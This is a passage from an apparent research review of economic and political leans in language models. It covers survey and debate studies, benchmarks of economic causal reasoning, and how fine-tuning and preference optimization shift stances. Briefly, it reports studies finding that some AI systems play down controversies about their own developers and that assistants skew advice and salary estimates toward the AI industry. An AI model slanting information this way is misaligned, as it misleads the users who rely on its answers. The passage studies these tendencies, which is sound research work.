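The ranking depends partly on the size of the changes in the forecasts. High growth was only 1.5 percentage points above low growth, whereas high inflation was 3 points above low inflation. GPT-4o mini's score changed by nearly the same amount per percentage point, about 2.0 for growth and 2.4 for inflation. The forecasts for environmental harm and bank stress contained no numbers, so the model could have interpreted them as changes of any size. A bigger limitation is that nobody gave the scenarios to voters or economists for comparison, since a conservative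 finance minister might also put unemployment first.

The experiment also reveals little about taxes and regulation themselves, because the direction of those policies is unspecified. The tax bill "changes" income and corporate tax rates, which could mean raising or lowering them, and the regulatory package "revises" the rules for labour, products and the environment. Only the trade policy has a clear direction, towards lower tariffs. GPT-4o mini gave it the highest average score, 64.5 compared with 61.4 across all five policies, which is a small sign of support for free trade. The same 128 sets of forecasts accompanied every policy, so the difference must come from the policy or the wording around it.

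### Regulation

The best matched-pair evidence on regulation concerns the environment. In the Swiss test, both Llama models' estimates of support for stronger environmental protection rose after post-training, but only the smaller model's rise was statistically significant. The statement concerns protection even at the expense of growth, which makes it partly economic, although many researchers would class it as an environmental question.

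Post-trained assistants answer similarly. On the 2022 CES climate questions, 32 of the 39 models were to the left of the average strong Democrat, and the median voter scored 0.14.

Neither result shows assistants' positions on rules for banks, employers or product markets. Someone can favour strict limits on pollution but few restrictions on hiring and firing. The Political Compass Test has the same problem. One of its statements, listed in *Revealing Fine-Grained Values and Opinions in Large Language Models* (2024), is that corporations need regulation because they "cannot be trusted to voluntarily protect the environment". A model's agreement could reflect distrust of corporations, concern for the environment or both.

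### Economic and social leans compared

Faulborn and colleagues found that, after post-training, assistants leaned about as far left on economics as on culture. They tested matched pairs of small, older models by whether their answers agreed or disagreed with a statement. *Measuring Argument Salience in LLM Responses* (Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan, 2026) examines how eight newer, finished assistants distribute emphasis when they write about both sides of a question.

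The assistants answered 28 debate questions, such as whether to abolish capital punishment, with length limits ranging from 50 words to none. Zuñiga and Poole-Dayan compared the answers with an existing list of 243 arguments for and against, written by a professional debater. Another model marked which arguments each answer made and how many words it used for each. *Priority* measures which arguments the assistants include when answers are limited to 50 to 200 words. *Elaboration* measures how much space each argument gets in longer answers. Positive scores mean more emphasis on left-wing arguments on the economic axis, and on libertarian rather than authoritarian arguments on the social axis.

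| Measure | Economic tilt | Economic tilt minus baseline | Social tilt | Social tilt minus baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Priority | 0.18 | 0.12 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Elaboration | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.23 | 0.19 |

The baseline is the score of a model that treats all the arguments alike. It is slightly above zero because the list contains a few more left-wing and libertarian arguments than right-wing and authoritarian ones.

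All eight assistants leaned more libertarian and more left-wing on economics than the baseline. When space is short, they favour libertarian arguments more strongly than left-wing economic ones, but in longer answers the left-wing economic lean is larger. A short answer about a minimum wage may therefore offer a fairly balanced choice of arguments, while a longer one gives the left-wing arguments more room.

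The order of the arguments shows less of an economic lean. On economic topics, 57.3% of answers opened with a left-wing argument, but 53% of the economic arguments on the list (41 of 77) are left-wing. On social topics, the figures are 62.5% and 52%.

Only nine of the 28 topics involve economics, so a few unusual questions could change the economic results. Emphasis is also different from stance, since an argument may need more words because it is harder to explain. The two studies also use different social axes. The evidence therefore doesn't establish whether the social or the economic lean is generally larger.

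### Markets, ownership and competition

Some World Values Survey questions would suit a test of attitudes to business. As worded in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026), respondents place themselves on two scales, one between more private and more government ownership of business and the other between "Competition is good" and "Competition is harmful". They also say how much confidence they have in major companies.

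In *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026) put the ownership and competition questions to four finished assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They report the answers only as part of broader indices. Ownership is one of six items in an index of economic intervention, and competition is one of ten in an index about work, growth and material security. The published results therefore don't show whether any of the assistants prefers private or public ownership. Their index of trust in institutions leaves out major companies.

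Matched comparisons suggest that post-training moves some models away from free markets. The OLMo 2 models opposed liberal economic policy more clearly after post-training. In the Swiss test, the smaller Llama model's estimated support for the free market fell by more than the margin of error, while the larger model's showed no clear change.

A brief literature search found no matched-pair results on private ownership, competition, monopoly, antitrust or trust in corporations, and no individual answers on antitrust from finished assistants. The Political Compass Test includes a statement that a genuine free market requires limits on the power of "predator multinationals" to create monopolies. A socialist and a free-market economist could both agree with it, so even a published answer would reveal little about a model's lean.

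### Attitudes to large firms

The closest thing to item-level evidence comes from business ethics. *A Detailed Study on LLM Biases Concerning Corporate Social Responsibility* (2025) reports how five finished assistants rated statements on a scale from 1 to 9. All five gave ratings above 7 to the idea that social responsibility and profitability are compatible. They disagreed about the statement "if the stockholders are unhappy, nothing else matters", which Claude (1.8), GPT (2.7) and Mistral (2.9) rejected, while DeepSeek (7.0) and Llama (7.4) tended to agree.

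Llama's answers are hard to reconcile. It also always gave the highest possible rating to the importance of ethics and social responsibility for an organization, which conflicts with the view that only stockholders matter. Llama may have tended to agree with whatever statement it was given.

An assistant may also treat its own developer differently from other companies. *Corporate Loyalty* (Finke and Casper, 2026) finds that some AI systems play down controversies about their creators. Such a model could look friendly to large firms when asked about its developer and hostile when asked about an oil company.

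### Choices that favour one industry

A model's recommendations can differ from the attitudes it expresses. An assistant could advise a client to buy shares in the largest companies and still support breaking those companies up, because the advice is based on expected returns rather than on a view about policy.

Trabelsi, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Pro-AI Bias in Large Language Models*, tested whether models favor one industry, AI, in their recommendations and estimates. They asked 11 finished assistants for five ranked suggestions on what to invest in, what to study, which career to choose or what kind of start-up to found. The prompts did not mention AI, but it appeared in 75% of the lists, usually in first place. It appeared in 41% of the investment lists. There is no correct frequency to compare these numbers with, and recommending AI may have been good advice.

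The researchers therefore had the assistants estimate salaries for 2,004 real jobs, pairing AI jobs with non-AI jobs of the same occupation, state, industry and level. The assistants overestimated pay by 11.0% for the AI jobs and 3.5% for the others. Changing only the job title to one related to AI raised the estimate by about 10%, whereas recorded pay differed by 2.7% between the matched jobs.

The size of this bias is uncertain because the recorded figure is the *prevailing wage*, an official benchmark used in applications to hire foreign workers. The US government generally sets it by occupation, area and level, so it can fail to reflect a real pay premium for AI work within an occupation. In a further test that didn't involve wages, the assistants overestimated the number of degrees and other credentials awarded by AI programmes by about 28% more than for similar computing programmes.

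This preference is for a field of work, and the finding does not show whether the assistants favour large AI companies over small ones. It does show that an assistant can score left of centre on a questionnaire and still favour an industry in practical advice. Trabelsi and colleagues tested no base models, so the preference could have come from enthusiastic pre-training text, from post-training or from both.

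### Evidence by issue

| Issue | Direction | Type of evidence | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending and healthcare | Left, often beyond the average strong Democrat | Finished assistants | Strong for American questions |
| Welfare | Left | Finished assistants; OLMo 2 before and after post-training | Moderate for a leftward shift |
| Taxes | Around the median American voter or to the right | Finished assistants | Weak, because the scale may be unreliable |
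| Redistribution | No detectable shift | Two matched pairs, one Swiss question | Weak |
| Social budgets | Less for pensions, more for housing and employment | Finished assistants | Moderate for the pattern, but not clearly left or right |
| Splitting money in games | Mostly equal, but selfish in some roles | Finished assistants | Moderate for the games, weak for policy |
| Macroeconomic goals | Unemployment first, growth and inflation low | Finished assistants | Moderate for the ranking, weak as evidence of a left lean |
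| Environmental regulation | Left | Two matched pairs, one clear shift; finished assistants | Moderate |
| Other regulation | Unknown | No separate results found | None |
| Free markets | Mostly away from free markets | OLMo 2 and two Llama pairs, one of which shows no clear change | Weak to moderate |
| Private ownership and competition | Unknown | Finished assistants, with answers reported only inside indices | None |
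| Antitrust and firm size | Unknown | No results found | None |
| Shareholders' interests | Assistants disagree | Finished assistants, one statement | Weak |
| The AI industry | Favourable | Finished assistants, recommendations and estimates | Strong for the field, none for firm size |

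## Whether the economic lean reflects evidence or ideology

A model that has learned economics should disagree with many voters, so some of its distance from public opinion could reflect knowledge rather than bias. The argument that models are biased is based on their mistakes. When researchers ask about policy effects that published studies have measured, most models are wrong more often when the finding favours free markets than when it favours government action.

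*Economic Experts versus Average Americans* (Sapienza and Zingales, 2013) compared a panel of leading economists with a representative sample of Americans and found that their agreement with policy statements differed by 35 percentage points on average. About three-quarters of the public thought a "Buy American" policy was good for manufacturing employment, compared with 11% of the economists, according to Chicago Booth's *Economists versus everyone else*. The gap was widest on the questions where economists agreed most with each other. Ideology and personal characteristics explained only part of the gap.

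This is a defense of a model that disagrees with voters, but it is a poor explanation of a lean to the left. Economists are often more pro-market than the public on the questions where the two groups differ most. Economics Observatory's *How do the views of experts and the public differ on big policy questions?* compared the panel's answers to ten statements with those of 100 members of the public. Among those who took a side, 7% of the economists and 80% of the public supported a law against excessive prices during a market shock, and 12% and 66% agreed that dominant corporations were a significant cause of high inflation. There were exceptions, such as a ban on advertising junk food, which 83% of the economists and 61% of the public thought would reduce child obesity. A model that had learned its positions from economists would therefore be to the right of voters on some questions and to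 the left on others.

### Questions of fact and questions of value

Whether to support a policy depends on its effects and how much each one matters. A *factual error* is a wrong belief about the effects. A *value difference* is a disagreement about how much they matter, which evidence about the effects can't settle.

The Kent A. Clark Center, which runs the panel of economists at the University of Chicago's business school, asked about both in a 2013 poll on raising the federal minimum wage to $9 an hour.

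| Statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree |
|---|---|---|---|
| It would be noticeably harder for low-skilled workers to find employment | 34% | 24% | 32% |
| The costs are small enough, compared with the benefits to low-skilled workers who find jobs, to make the policy desirable | 47% | 32% | 11% |

Only 11% rejected the policy, so at least 23% of the panel expected it to make jobs harder to find but did not reject it. Joseph Altonji of Yale expected a small loss of jobs but thought higher pay would more than make up for it. Robert Hall of Stanford objected that workers with somewhat more skill would gain at the expense of the least skilled. Austan Goolsbee of Chicago wrote that the answer depends on "what your social welfare function looks like", meaning how much weight you give to each person's gains and losses.

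Suppose raising the minimum wage from $7.25 to $9 causes 3 of every 100 low-paid workers to lose their jobs. The other 97 gain $1.75 an hour each, or $169.75 in total, and the three lose $7.25 each, or $21.75. Leaving aside employers and prices, someone who counts every dollar equally will support the increase. Someone who accepts the same numbers but thinks a dollar lost with a job matters ten times as much as a dollar gained in a pay rise will oppose it. A model that predicted no job losses would be factually wrong, whether it supported or opposed the increase.

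Evidence and ideology are easy to confuse in the debate over rent control. In 2012, just 2% of the panel agreed that limits on rent increases had improved the amount and quality of affordable housing, as Roytburg (2025) reports in *Zohran Mamdani's signature housing policy is widely loathed by economists. Here's why*. New Yorkers nevertheless elected Mamdani as mayor in 2025 on a promise to freeze rents in the city's rent-stabilized apartments. His supporters argue that tenants cannot wait years for new construction, which is largely a claim about whose needs come first. Pinelopi Goldberg, one of the economists, told the Kent A. Clark Center that price controls discourage supply, but that without them only the richest 1% would be left in Manhattan. A model contradicts the panel if it predicts that a freeze will produce more housing, but not if it supports a freeze to protect existing tenants.

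The facts are also less settled than the 2% figure suggests. Roytburg cites a study of San Francisco in which rent control reduced the supply of rental housing by 15%. American University's *How Rent-Control Intensity Relates to Tenant Outcomes in California Cities, 2010–2019* describes research that found no consistent link between rent control and the construction of rental units. Both findings could be right, because many landlords in San Francisco turned existing apartments into condominiums or owner-occupied homes, and a count of new units would not include those losses.

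Questionnaires about whether a model supports a policy cannot separate factual errors from value differences. Chupilkin came closer to measuring values alone by giving the models forecasts of each policy's effects, so the models only had to weigh those effects. Researchers can also test factual beliefs by asking only what a policy's effects are.

### Predicting the results of published studies

*Ideological Bias in LLMs' Economic Causal Reasoning* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) did this with claims about cause and effect. The claims came from *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that largely the same team built from 2,595 empirical papers later published in eight leading economics and finance journals. GPT-5 mini read each paper three times and extracted pairs of a treatment, such as a higher minimum wage, and an outcome, such as employment. The researchers kept pairs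 that appeared in at least two readings. They labelled each effect as positive, negative, not significant or mixed, following the specification that the paper's authors preferred, and added a description of the setting.

Three other models then scored the claims for quality, and the researchers dropped about a quarter of the claims, leaving 10,490. Economics professors checked a sample and approved 86.6% of the claims in it that had passed this filter. The answer key therefore contains some mistakes, although there is no obvious reason for them to favour one ideology.

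Lee and colleagues identified politically contested claims by asking four models what effect two kinds of economist would expect, one who favours active government to correct market failures and reduce inequality, and one who favours markets and limited government. They gave the models the paper's title, which can hint at the result, but not the result itself. They took the models' majority vote for each ideology and counted a claim as contested if the two votes differed. In 878 of the 1,056 contested claims, the published result matched one of the two expectations, the interventionist one in 507 cases and the market-oriented one in 371. Two economics professors accepted more than 93% of the classifications in a sample, but they were reviewing existing labels, which is easier than assigning their own.

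The researchers then told 20 models to act as expert economists and predict the effect from the setting, the treatment and the outcome. In one setting from the benchmark, the minimum wage rose from $4.25 to $5.05 an hour around the time of a regional recession. Suppose interventionists expect employment to increase as a result and market-oriented economists expect it to fall. The model's error leans towards intervention if it predicts an increase when the study found a fall, and towards the market if it predicts a fall when the study found an increase. An answer of "no effect" would be wrong in both cases without leaning either way.

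On average, the models were right about 70.3% of the findings that interventionists would expect and 59.8% of those that market-oriented economists would expect, a gap of 10.5 points. The gap was 8.5 points for closed models and 14.2 for open-weight ones. Of the 20 models, 17 did better on the interventionist findings. The other three, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, were among the newer models tested and did slightly better on the market-oriented findings, by 0.4 to 3.3 points.

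The gap varied widely by subject. It was 20.2 points in healthcare, 14.7 in welfare and redistribution, and 1.0 in trade, although trade had only 38 claims. Rewording the prompt made little difference, and so did comparing claims of similar difficulty, which left a gap of 9.5 points.

### How much of the gap is ideology

A model without any political preference could also produce a gap, because 57.7% of the published results in this test favour intervention. Suppose a model knows the answer to a share $k$ of the claims and guesses the rest, choosing the interventionist answer 57.7% of the time because that is how often it is right. Its accuracy gap is

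$$(1-k)(0.577 - 0.423) = 0.154\,(1-k)$$

If $k$ is 0.3, the model gets 70.4% of the interventionist findings right and 59.6% of the market-oriented ones, almost exactly the averages that Lee and colleagues found. Matching the claims by difficulty doesn't remove this problem, because the researchers rescored the same answers, with the same guessing habits, on a smaller set of claims.

Their other measure handles this problem better. It is the number of wrong answers that lean towards intervention minus the number that lean towards the market, divided by all errors. The guessing model would score zero because it would make equal numbers of both errors. If it guessed on every finding, it would wrongly answer "intervention" on 57.7% of the 371 market-oriented findings and "market" on 42.3% of the 507 interventionist ones, which is about 214 errors in each direction. If it guessed on only a share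 of the findings, both numbers would shrink in proportion. A positive score therefore suggests a lean beyond the one in the literature.

The average score was 2.3% for closed models and 7.3% for open-weight ones, and 15 of the 20 models scored above zero. Scores ranged from -10.2% for Claude Opus 4.6 to 16.9% for Qwen 3 8B. Five models also had accuracy gaps above 15.4 points, the most that this kind of guessing can produce. So some models seem to favour interventionist answers more than the evidence warrants, but for the average model the excess is much smaller than the 10.5-point gap suggests.

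The published literature may be unbalanced. Lee and colleagues point out that researchers choose which questions to study and that some results are easier to publish than others. A model that reproduces the literature's share of interventionist findings has learned a bias if those findings are overrepresented, or something true about the effects of policy if they are not. The experiment doesn't show which is the case, and the healthcare gap is especially hard to interpret without knowing how the published results in that field divide.

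### Agreement with a panel of economists

Gürdal and Torul (2026), in *Silicon Experts*, compared models' answers with economists' opinions instead of published estimates. They gave 15 models from five developers a set of 885 statements that the Kent A. Clark Center had put to its American, European and finance panels between November 2011 and January 2026. Each model had to answer as an expert academic economist, on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", and give a short explanation. The models chose the economists' most common answer between 45% and 65% of the time.

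The researchers then checked which economists the models agreed with. They classed economists at the University of Chicago and the Hoover Institution as market-oriented ("freshwater"), and those at Harvard, MIT and Berkeley as interventionist ("saltwater"). For each statement, they compared how often a model agreed with each group with how often it agreed with economists at other institutions. The table shows the extra agreement with each group, in percentage points.

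| Model | Market-oriented institutions | Interventionist institutions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.78 | 1.85 |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 2.24 | 1.04 |
| Grok 4.1 | 1.77 | 0.49 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.61 | 1.33 |
| GPT-5.2 | 1.80 | 1.89 |

Only 10 of the 15 models agreed more with market-oriented economists than with interventionist ones. Gürdal and Torul overstate this result by reporting the number as 13, which is how many models agreed significantly more with market-oriented economists than with economists in neither group. The standard errors are between half and two-thirds of a point, so of the five models in the table, only Claude shows a clear difference between its agreement with the market-oriented and interventionist groups.

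An economist's university is only a rough guide to their politics. In the minimum wage poll, Michael Greenstone of the University of Chicago wrote that the evidence "now pretty decisively shows no employment effect", which is not a typical free-market view. Answer style could also affect how often models match economists. A match requires both to choose the same option, and the models almost never chose "strongly agree", whereas the economists chose it 13.1% of the time. If economists at Chicago choose it less often than those at Harvard, models will match the Chicago economists more often even when everyone holds the same opinion.

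The models' written explanations pointed the other way. Gürdal and Torul had Claude Sonnet 4.6 imitate three well-known economists, including Daron Acemoglu of MIT as an interventionist and John Cochrane of Hoover as a market-oriented one. On the 346 statements where the simulated Acemoglu and Cochrane clearly disagreed, they measured whether each model's explanation was closer in meaning to Acemoglu's or Cochrane's. The explanations of 14 of the 15 models were closer to Acemoglu's.

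This result is weaker evidence than the comparison with real answers because it depends on how Claude represents the two men's views. Acemoglu is on the panel, so the researchers could have used his actual votes. Their method of inferring a position from an explanation is also imprecise. The inferred positions matched the panel's most common answer at most 38% of the time, well below the rate for the models' direct answers.

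### How both results can hold

The two studies measure different things, so a model can match Chicago economists slightly more often than Harvard economists across hundreds of statements and still predict results that are too favourable to government programmes in particular studies. The panel comparison shows whose answers a model matches most often, but not whether the model is to the left or right of economists as a whole. It also doesn't separate facts from values, because the panel's statements include both predictions and judgments about whether a policy is desirable.

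The two studies also differ in the subjects they cover. International economics is the largest field in the panel study, with 163 of the 885 statements, but trade accounts for only 38 of the 878 claims in the study of published results, and the gap on those claims was almost zero. Economists of both traditions mostly favour freer trade, so a model that reflects their consensus will seem pro-market to much of the public without favouring either tradition. The largest gaps were in healthcare and welfare, so a model could favour intervention in those areas more than the evidence supports and still give conventional answers about tariffs.

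A model can be closer to economists than to voters without being neutral. Sapienza suggested to WAMC (2013), a public radio station, that economists think about average effects across the country, while other people may think about those who lose out. A trade agreement can raise average incomes and also close a town's main factory. Someone who opposes it for the town's sake may understand the economics well. A model that treats the economists' answer as correct has adopted their way of weighing gains and losses as well as their facts.

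### What post-training contributes

Gürdal and Torul tested no base models, so their study can't show whether post-training moved models towards either group of economists. Lee and colleagues tested two matched pairs of base and post-trained models, both made by Alibaba.

| Model | Accuracy on contested claims (base, tuned) | Accuracy gap in favour of interventionist findings (base, tuned) | Direction of errors (base, tuned) |
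|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 14B | 44.3%, 52.2% | 11.5, 16.4 points | -2.0%, 9.6% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 46.3%, 57.5% | 9.9, 20.3 points | 1.9%, 16.9% |

Lee and colleagues conclude that the bias may begin in pre-training and that post-training can sharpen it. The accuracy gaps fit that account, because about half to two-thirds of each gap was already present in the base model. The direction of the errors instead fits the view that post-training creates the lean, because both base models scored close to zero, as would a model that guesses in line with the literature. But a score near zero could also come from a mix of random answers and a real preference for intervention. A model choosing at random between the two ideologies' answers would score about -15%, because the test has more interventionist findings to get wrong.

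Two pairs of models from one developer can't settle this. A better test would compare base and post-trained versions of models from several developers, using equal numbers of interventionist and market-oriented findings in each subject. The base models would need a few worked examples, balanced between the two ideologies, to show them the format. Researchers should keep only claims that a model answers the same way when the order of the options changes. They could then report how often each version is right separately from which way it errs. This matters because post-training made both Qwen models more accurate, and there is some evidence that training for truthfulness moves models left.

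The same pairs should also be tested on value questions that supply the facts, as in Chupilkin's experiment. If post-training changed only those answers, it would have changed the model's priorities but not its understanding of economics. If it also made the model's predictions less accurate for market-oriented findings, the lean would include factual error.

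## Which training stage moves stances

In experiments on small open models, supervised fine-tuning changes models' stances a lot within the first tenth of training. Preference optimization on ordinary data then has a smaller effect, because the chosen and rejected answers mostly take the same position. When researchers pair answers that take opposite positions, preference optimization can also change a model's stance on economic policy a lot. The content of the training data therefore matters at least as much as the stage.

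### Stances during supervised fine-tuning

Bhatia and colleagues trained four base models, the 3- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Llama 3 and the 4- and 8-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3, on WildChat or Alpaca. They saved a copy of the model every 500 steps for WildChat and every 100 for Alpaca, and had every copy answer the same 550 value-laden questions. The questions, 50 on each of 11 topics, came from prompts written by people in 75 countries. GPT-4o labeled the stance of each answer, and two of the researchers checked 100 of the labels and agreed with 92%.

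They describe each change with two numbers. *Drift magnitude* is the change in the average probability of a stance $s$ between two checkpoints $t$ and $t'$:

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s)$$

*Drift time* is the share of training steps that pass before that probability comes within the margin of error of its highest or lowest point.

On immigration, fine-tuning on WildChat raised the smaller Llama model's probability of a neutral answer by 0.38, with a drift time of 0.09. Fine-tuning on Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised support for immigration by 0.15. No drift time for SFT is below 0.09, which suggests that this value marks the first saved copy and that the change may have been complete even earlier.

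Of the 11 topics, "progressive economic and social policies" is the most closely related to economics. The last column of the table is the change in support minus the change in opposition, so a positive number means a net move to the left.

| Model | SFT data | Support | Neutral | Oppose | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 3B | WildChat | -0.38 | +0.66 | -0.28 | -0.10 |
| Llama 3 3B | Alpaca | +0.03 | +0.14 | -0.17 | +0.20 |
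| Llama 3 8B | WildChat | -0.39 | +0.66 | -0.27 | -0.12 |
| Llama 3 8B | Alpaca | +0.06 | +0.16 | -0.22 | +0.28 |
| Qwen 3 4B | WildChat | -0.31 | +0.59 | -0.27 | -0.04 |
| Qwen 3 4B | Alpaca | 0.00 | +0.21 | -0.20 | +0.20 |
| Qwen 3 8B | WildChat | -0.45 | +0.61 | -0.17 | -0.28 |
| Qwen 3 8B | Alpaca | -0.06 | +0.16 | -0.10 | +0.04 |

All four models moved left after training on Alpaca, mostly because they stopped opposing progressive policies. After training on WildChat, they became overwhelmingly neutral. The models copied the stances in their training data, where 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples are neutral and 67% of the relevant Alpaca examples are supportive.

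A model's net support for progressive policies can fall because it takes sides less often, so the negative net changes on WildChat do not show that the models became more conservative. For example, a base model might support progressive policies in 55% of its answers, oppose them in 35% and be neutral in 10%. After the changes in the first row, it would support them in 17% and oppose them in 7%. Its net support would halve, from 20 points to 10, but its ratio of support to opposition would rise from 1.6 to 2.4. The published results for this topic don't include the starting levels, so the ratio could have moved either way.

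The leftward move on Alpaca more likely came from OpenAI's text-davinci-003, the model that wrote Alpaca's answers, than from a general tendency to agree. Santurkar and colleagues had found that text-davinci-003 agreed most with liberals. A tendency to agree could also look like a leftward move, since support is the left-wing answer on most of the topics. But support for the death penalty is usually right-wing, and all four Alpaca models moved slightly away from it, by a net 0.05 to 0.11, which a tendency to agree would not produce.

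These figures are limited evidence about economics because the topic mixes economic and social policy. GPT-4o's labels also look unreliable on at least one other topic, where Alpaca apparently raised the smaller Llama model's support for "racism" by 0.13. On "work-life balance and fair labor rights", the other topic with economic content, WildChat raised neutrality by only about 0.2.

### Why ordinary preference data changes little

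Bhatia and colleagues then continued training the SFT models on two popular preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs of answers from each. They used PPO, DPO and *SimPO*, a method similar to DPO that drops the reference model and stops widening the gap between the two answers once the chosen one is ahead by a set margin. They conclude that preference optimization caused "minimal to no" drift.

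Calling the effect of preference optimization minimal is somewhat too strong. The drift magnitudes published for UltraFeedback cover abortion, immigration and climate change. Under DPO no stance moved by more than 0.13, but support for climate action rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO. These changes are smaller than the largest ones from SFT, but the SimPO change is comparable to a 27-point rise in public support in a poll. There are no published figures for ordinary preference data on the economic topic.

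Their explanation for the small changes is a low *value gap*. In most pairs, the chosen and rejected answers take nearly the same stance and differ in length, tone or style. The DPO loss shows why this matters. The probability of an answer $y$ is the probability of taking its stance $s$ multiplied by the probability of its particular wording given that stance:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \pi(s \mid x)\,\pi(y \mid s, x)$$

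DPO compares how much training has raised the probability of the chosen answer with how much it has raised the probability of the rejected one. If both answers have the same stance, the factor $\pi(s \mid x)$ changes equally for both and cancels out.

Take a model that supports a higher minimum wage half the time and opposes it half the time. In one training pair, the chosen answer supports the increase in three clear paragraphs and the rejected answer supports it in one rambling paragraph. Suppose training raises the probability of support from 0.5 to 0.8 without changing the wording. Both answers become 1.6 times as likely. With $\beta = 0.1$, the bracket in the loss is

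$$0.1\,(\ln 1.6 - \ln 1.6) = 0$$

and the loss stays at 0.69. Moving the stance has gained nothing, and only better wording will lower the loss.

Now replace the rejected answer with a clear one that opposes the increase. The same change makes the chosen answer 1.6 times as likely and the rejected one 0.4 times as likely. The bracket becomes

$$0.1\,(\ln 1.6 - \ln 0.4) = 0.14$$

and the loss falls to 0.63, so training now rewards the change of stance.

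Because of the cancellation, the loss neither rewards nor penalizes a stance that both answers in a pair share, but it doesn't prevent that stance from changing. All answers come from the same weights, so training on style could still move stances as a side effect. In a minority of pairs, the two answers could also differ in the values they express.

### Pairs with opposite stances

To test their explanation, Bhatia and colleagues had Qwen 2.5 72B write two answers to each of 9,453 prompts, one supporting a given value and one opposing it. They made two versions of the dataset, one in which the supporting answer was always chosen and one in which it was always rejected. Each cell in the table shows the change in the stance that training rewarded, for progressive economic and social policies.

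| Method and rewarded stance | Llama 3 3B, after WildChat | Qwen 3 4B, after WildChat | After Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, support | -0.02 | -0.05 | +0.08 |
| PPO, oppose | +0.06 | +0.01 | +0.54 |
| DPO, support | +0.77 | +0.75 | +0.21 |
| DPO, oppose | +0.63 | +0.23 | +0.31 |
| SimPO, support | +0.34 | +0.21 | -0.03 |
| SimPO, oppose | +0.01 | -0.01 | +0.09 |

(The last column is a single set of numbers because the appendix prints identical magnitudes for Llama and Qwen, probably by mistake.)

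DPO moved stances most after training on WildChat. The smaller Llama model went from mostly neutral to taking whichever side the training rewarded. Qwen moved much further towards progressive policies than against them, and SimPO moved both models only towards them. Reversing the training labels therefore does not necessarily reverse the result. Bhatia and colleagues attribute DPO's asymmetry to the starting model. In their account, DPO can more easily strengthen a stance the model already tends to take than add a new one.

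They also conclude that PPO largely preserves the stances learned in SFT, and they attribute this to its penalty for moving away from the starting model. This does not always hold, since PPO raised opposition by 0.54 in the Alpaca results, more than DPO did. The difference may come from what the starting models write. PPO can only reward answers the model produces, and after WildChat the model nearly always stays neutral, so PPO has few opposing answers to reward.

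Another weakness of the comparison between methods is that the learning rate, which scales every update to the weights, was 20 times higher for DPO than for PPO and SimPO. These are common settings for each method, but they make it hard to say how much of DPO's larger effect comes from its loss function. They don't undermine the value-gap explanation, because DPO with the same high learning rate barely moved stances when trained on ordinary pairs.

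### The order of the stages

Developers usually combine several stages, each starting from the model the previous one produced. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, compared five such combinations on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 3 8B and OLMo 2 7B. They used Pew survey questions on which two groups' most common answers differ, including 200 that divide Democrats from Republicans. They had a model write 25 variants of each training question and built 11 training sets, in which the share of answers matching the first group ranged from 0% to 100%.

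All five paths start with SFT. One stops there, one adds DPO, one adds *group relative policy optimization* (GRPO), and two add both, in opposite orders. In GRPO, the model writes several answers to each prompt, and training favours those that earn a higher reward than the rest of the group. The researchers used imbalanced data only in the last stage of each path.

They score a model by the number of questions on which it sides with each group:

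$$Agr = \frac{n_1}{n_1 + n_2}$$

A model *amplifies* an imbalance if this score is further from one half than the Democratic share of the training answers is. If 70% of the training answers are Democratic and the model sides with Democrats on 90% of the questions, it amplifies the imbalance by 0.20.

All five paths amplified the imbalance on questions whose variants were in the training data. The models also moved towards the majority on other questions, though less, and this effect levelled off once one group supplied about 70% of the answers. Amplification persisted when the researchers mixed in general task data. This matters for real SFT datasets such as OLMo 3's, whose few political examples lean heavily to the left.

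Amplification was weakest when GRPO followed DPO and remained strong when DPO followed GRPO. Liu and colleagues suggest that DPO makes a model so confident that its sampled answers all agree and earn equal rewards, which leaves GRPO with no training signal. DPO trains on fixed pairs, so an earlier GRPO stage doesn't weaken it in this way.

The training method also affects how easily a developer can remove a lean. Liu and colleagues trained 11 copies of Llama 3.1 8B to side with Democrats on anywhere from 0% to 99% of the party questions, then tried to bring them back to 50%. A second round of SFT on a roughly balanced dataset did so from any starting point. DPO on balanced data left the copies close to where they had started, and the most extreme copies needed data with a clear majority of opposing answers to reach 50%. Some training sequences that included GRPO could not restore balance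 with any mixture of answers.

DPO's persistence follows from its loss. For a single question, suppose a share $p$ of the pairs prefer a left-wing answer to a right-wing one and the rest prefer the reverse. The loss is lowest when

$$\text{new odds} = \text{starting odds} \times \left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

where the odds are the probability of the left-wing answer divided by that of the right-wing one. Balanced pairs have $p = 0.5$, which multiplies the odds by 1 and leaves the lean as it was. With $\beta = 0.1$, a set of pairs that favours the left-wing answer 60% of the time multiplies the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. A model that began evenly divided would then give the left-wing answer 98% of the time. SFT has no such memory, because its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the shares in the data, wherever it started. (Actual training usually stops before reaching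 these points, and what a model learns from one question affects its answers to others.)

The formula can explain both studies' results. Neither ordinary preference pairs with no value gap nor politically balanced pairs provide a training signal that would change a lean from SFT. A small but consistent gap could have a large effect if training continued long enough. To remove a left-wing economic lean with DPO, a developer would therefore need pairs that favour right-wing answers more often than not, or else a new round of SFT.

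Two models with the same score can also differ in how easily their positions can be reversed. Liu and colleagues told models to disregard earlier instructions and give the other party's answer. After two stages of training, models that had been neutral throughout switched sides on 58% of the questions where they had agreed with the party they were slightly closer to. The figure was 14% for models that had sided with Democrats throughout and 2% for those that had sided with Republicans throughout. It was also 2% for models that began Republican and ended Democratic, but undoing part of the last weight update returned 59% of their answers to the Republican side. A survey of these finished models would not show that they had started out Republican.

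### Narrower defaults and lost flexibility

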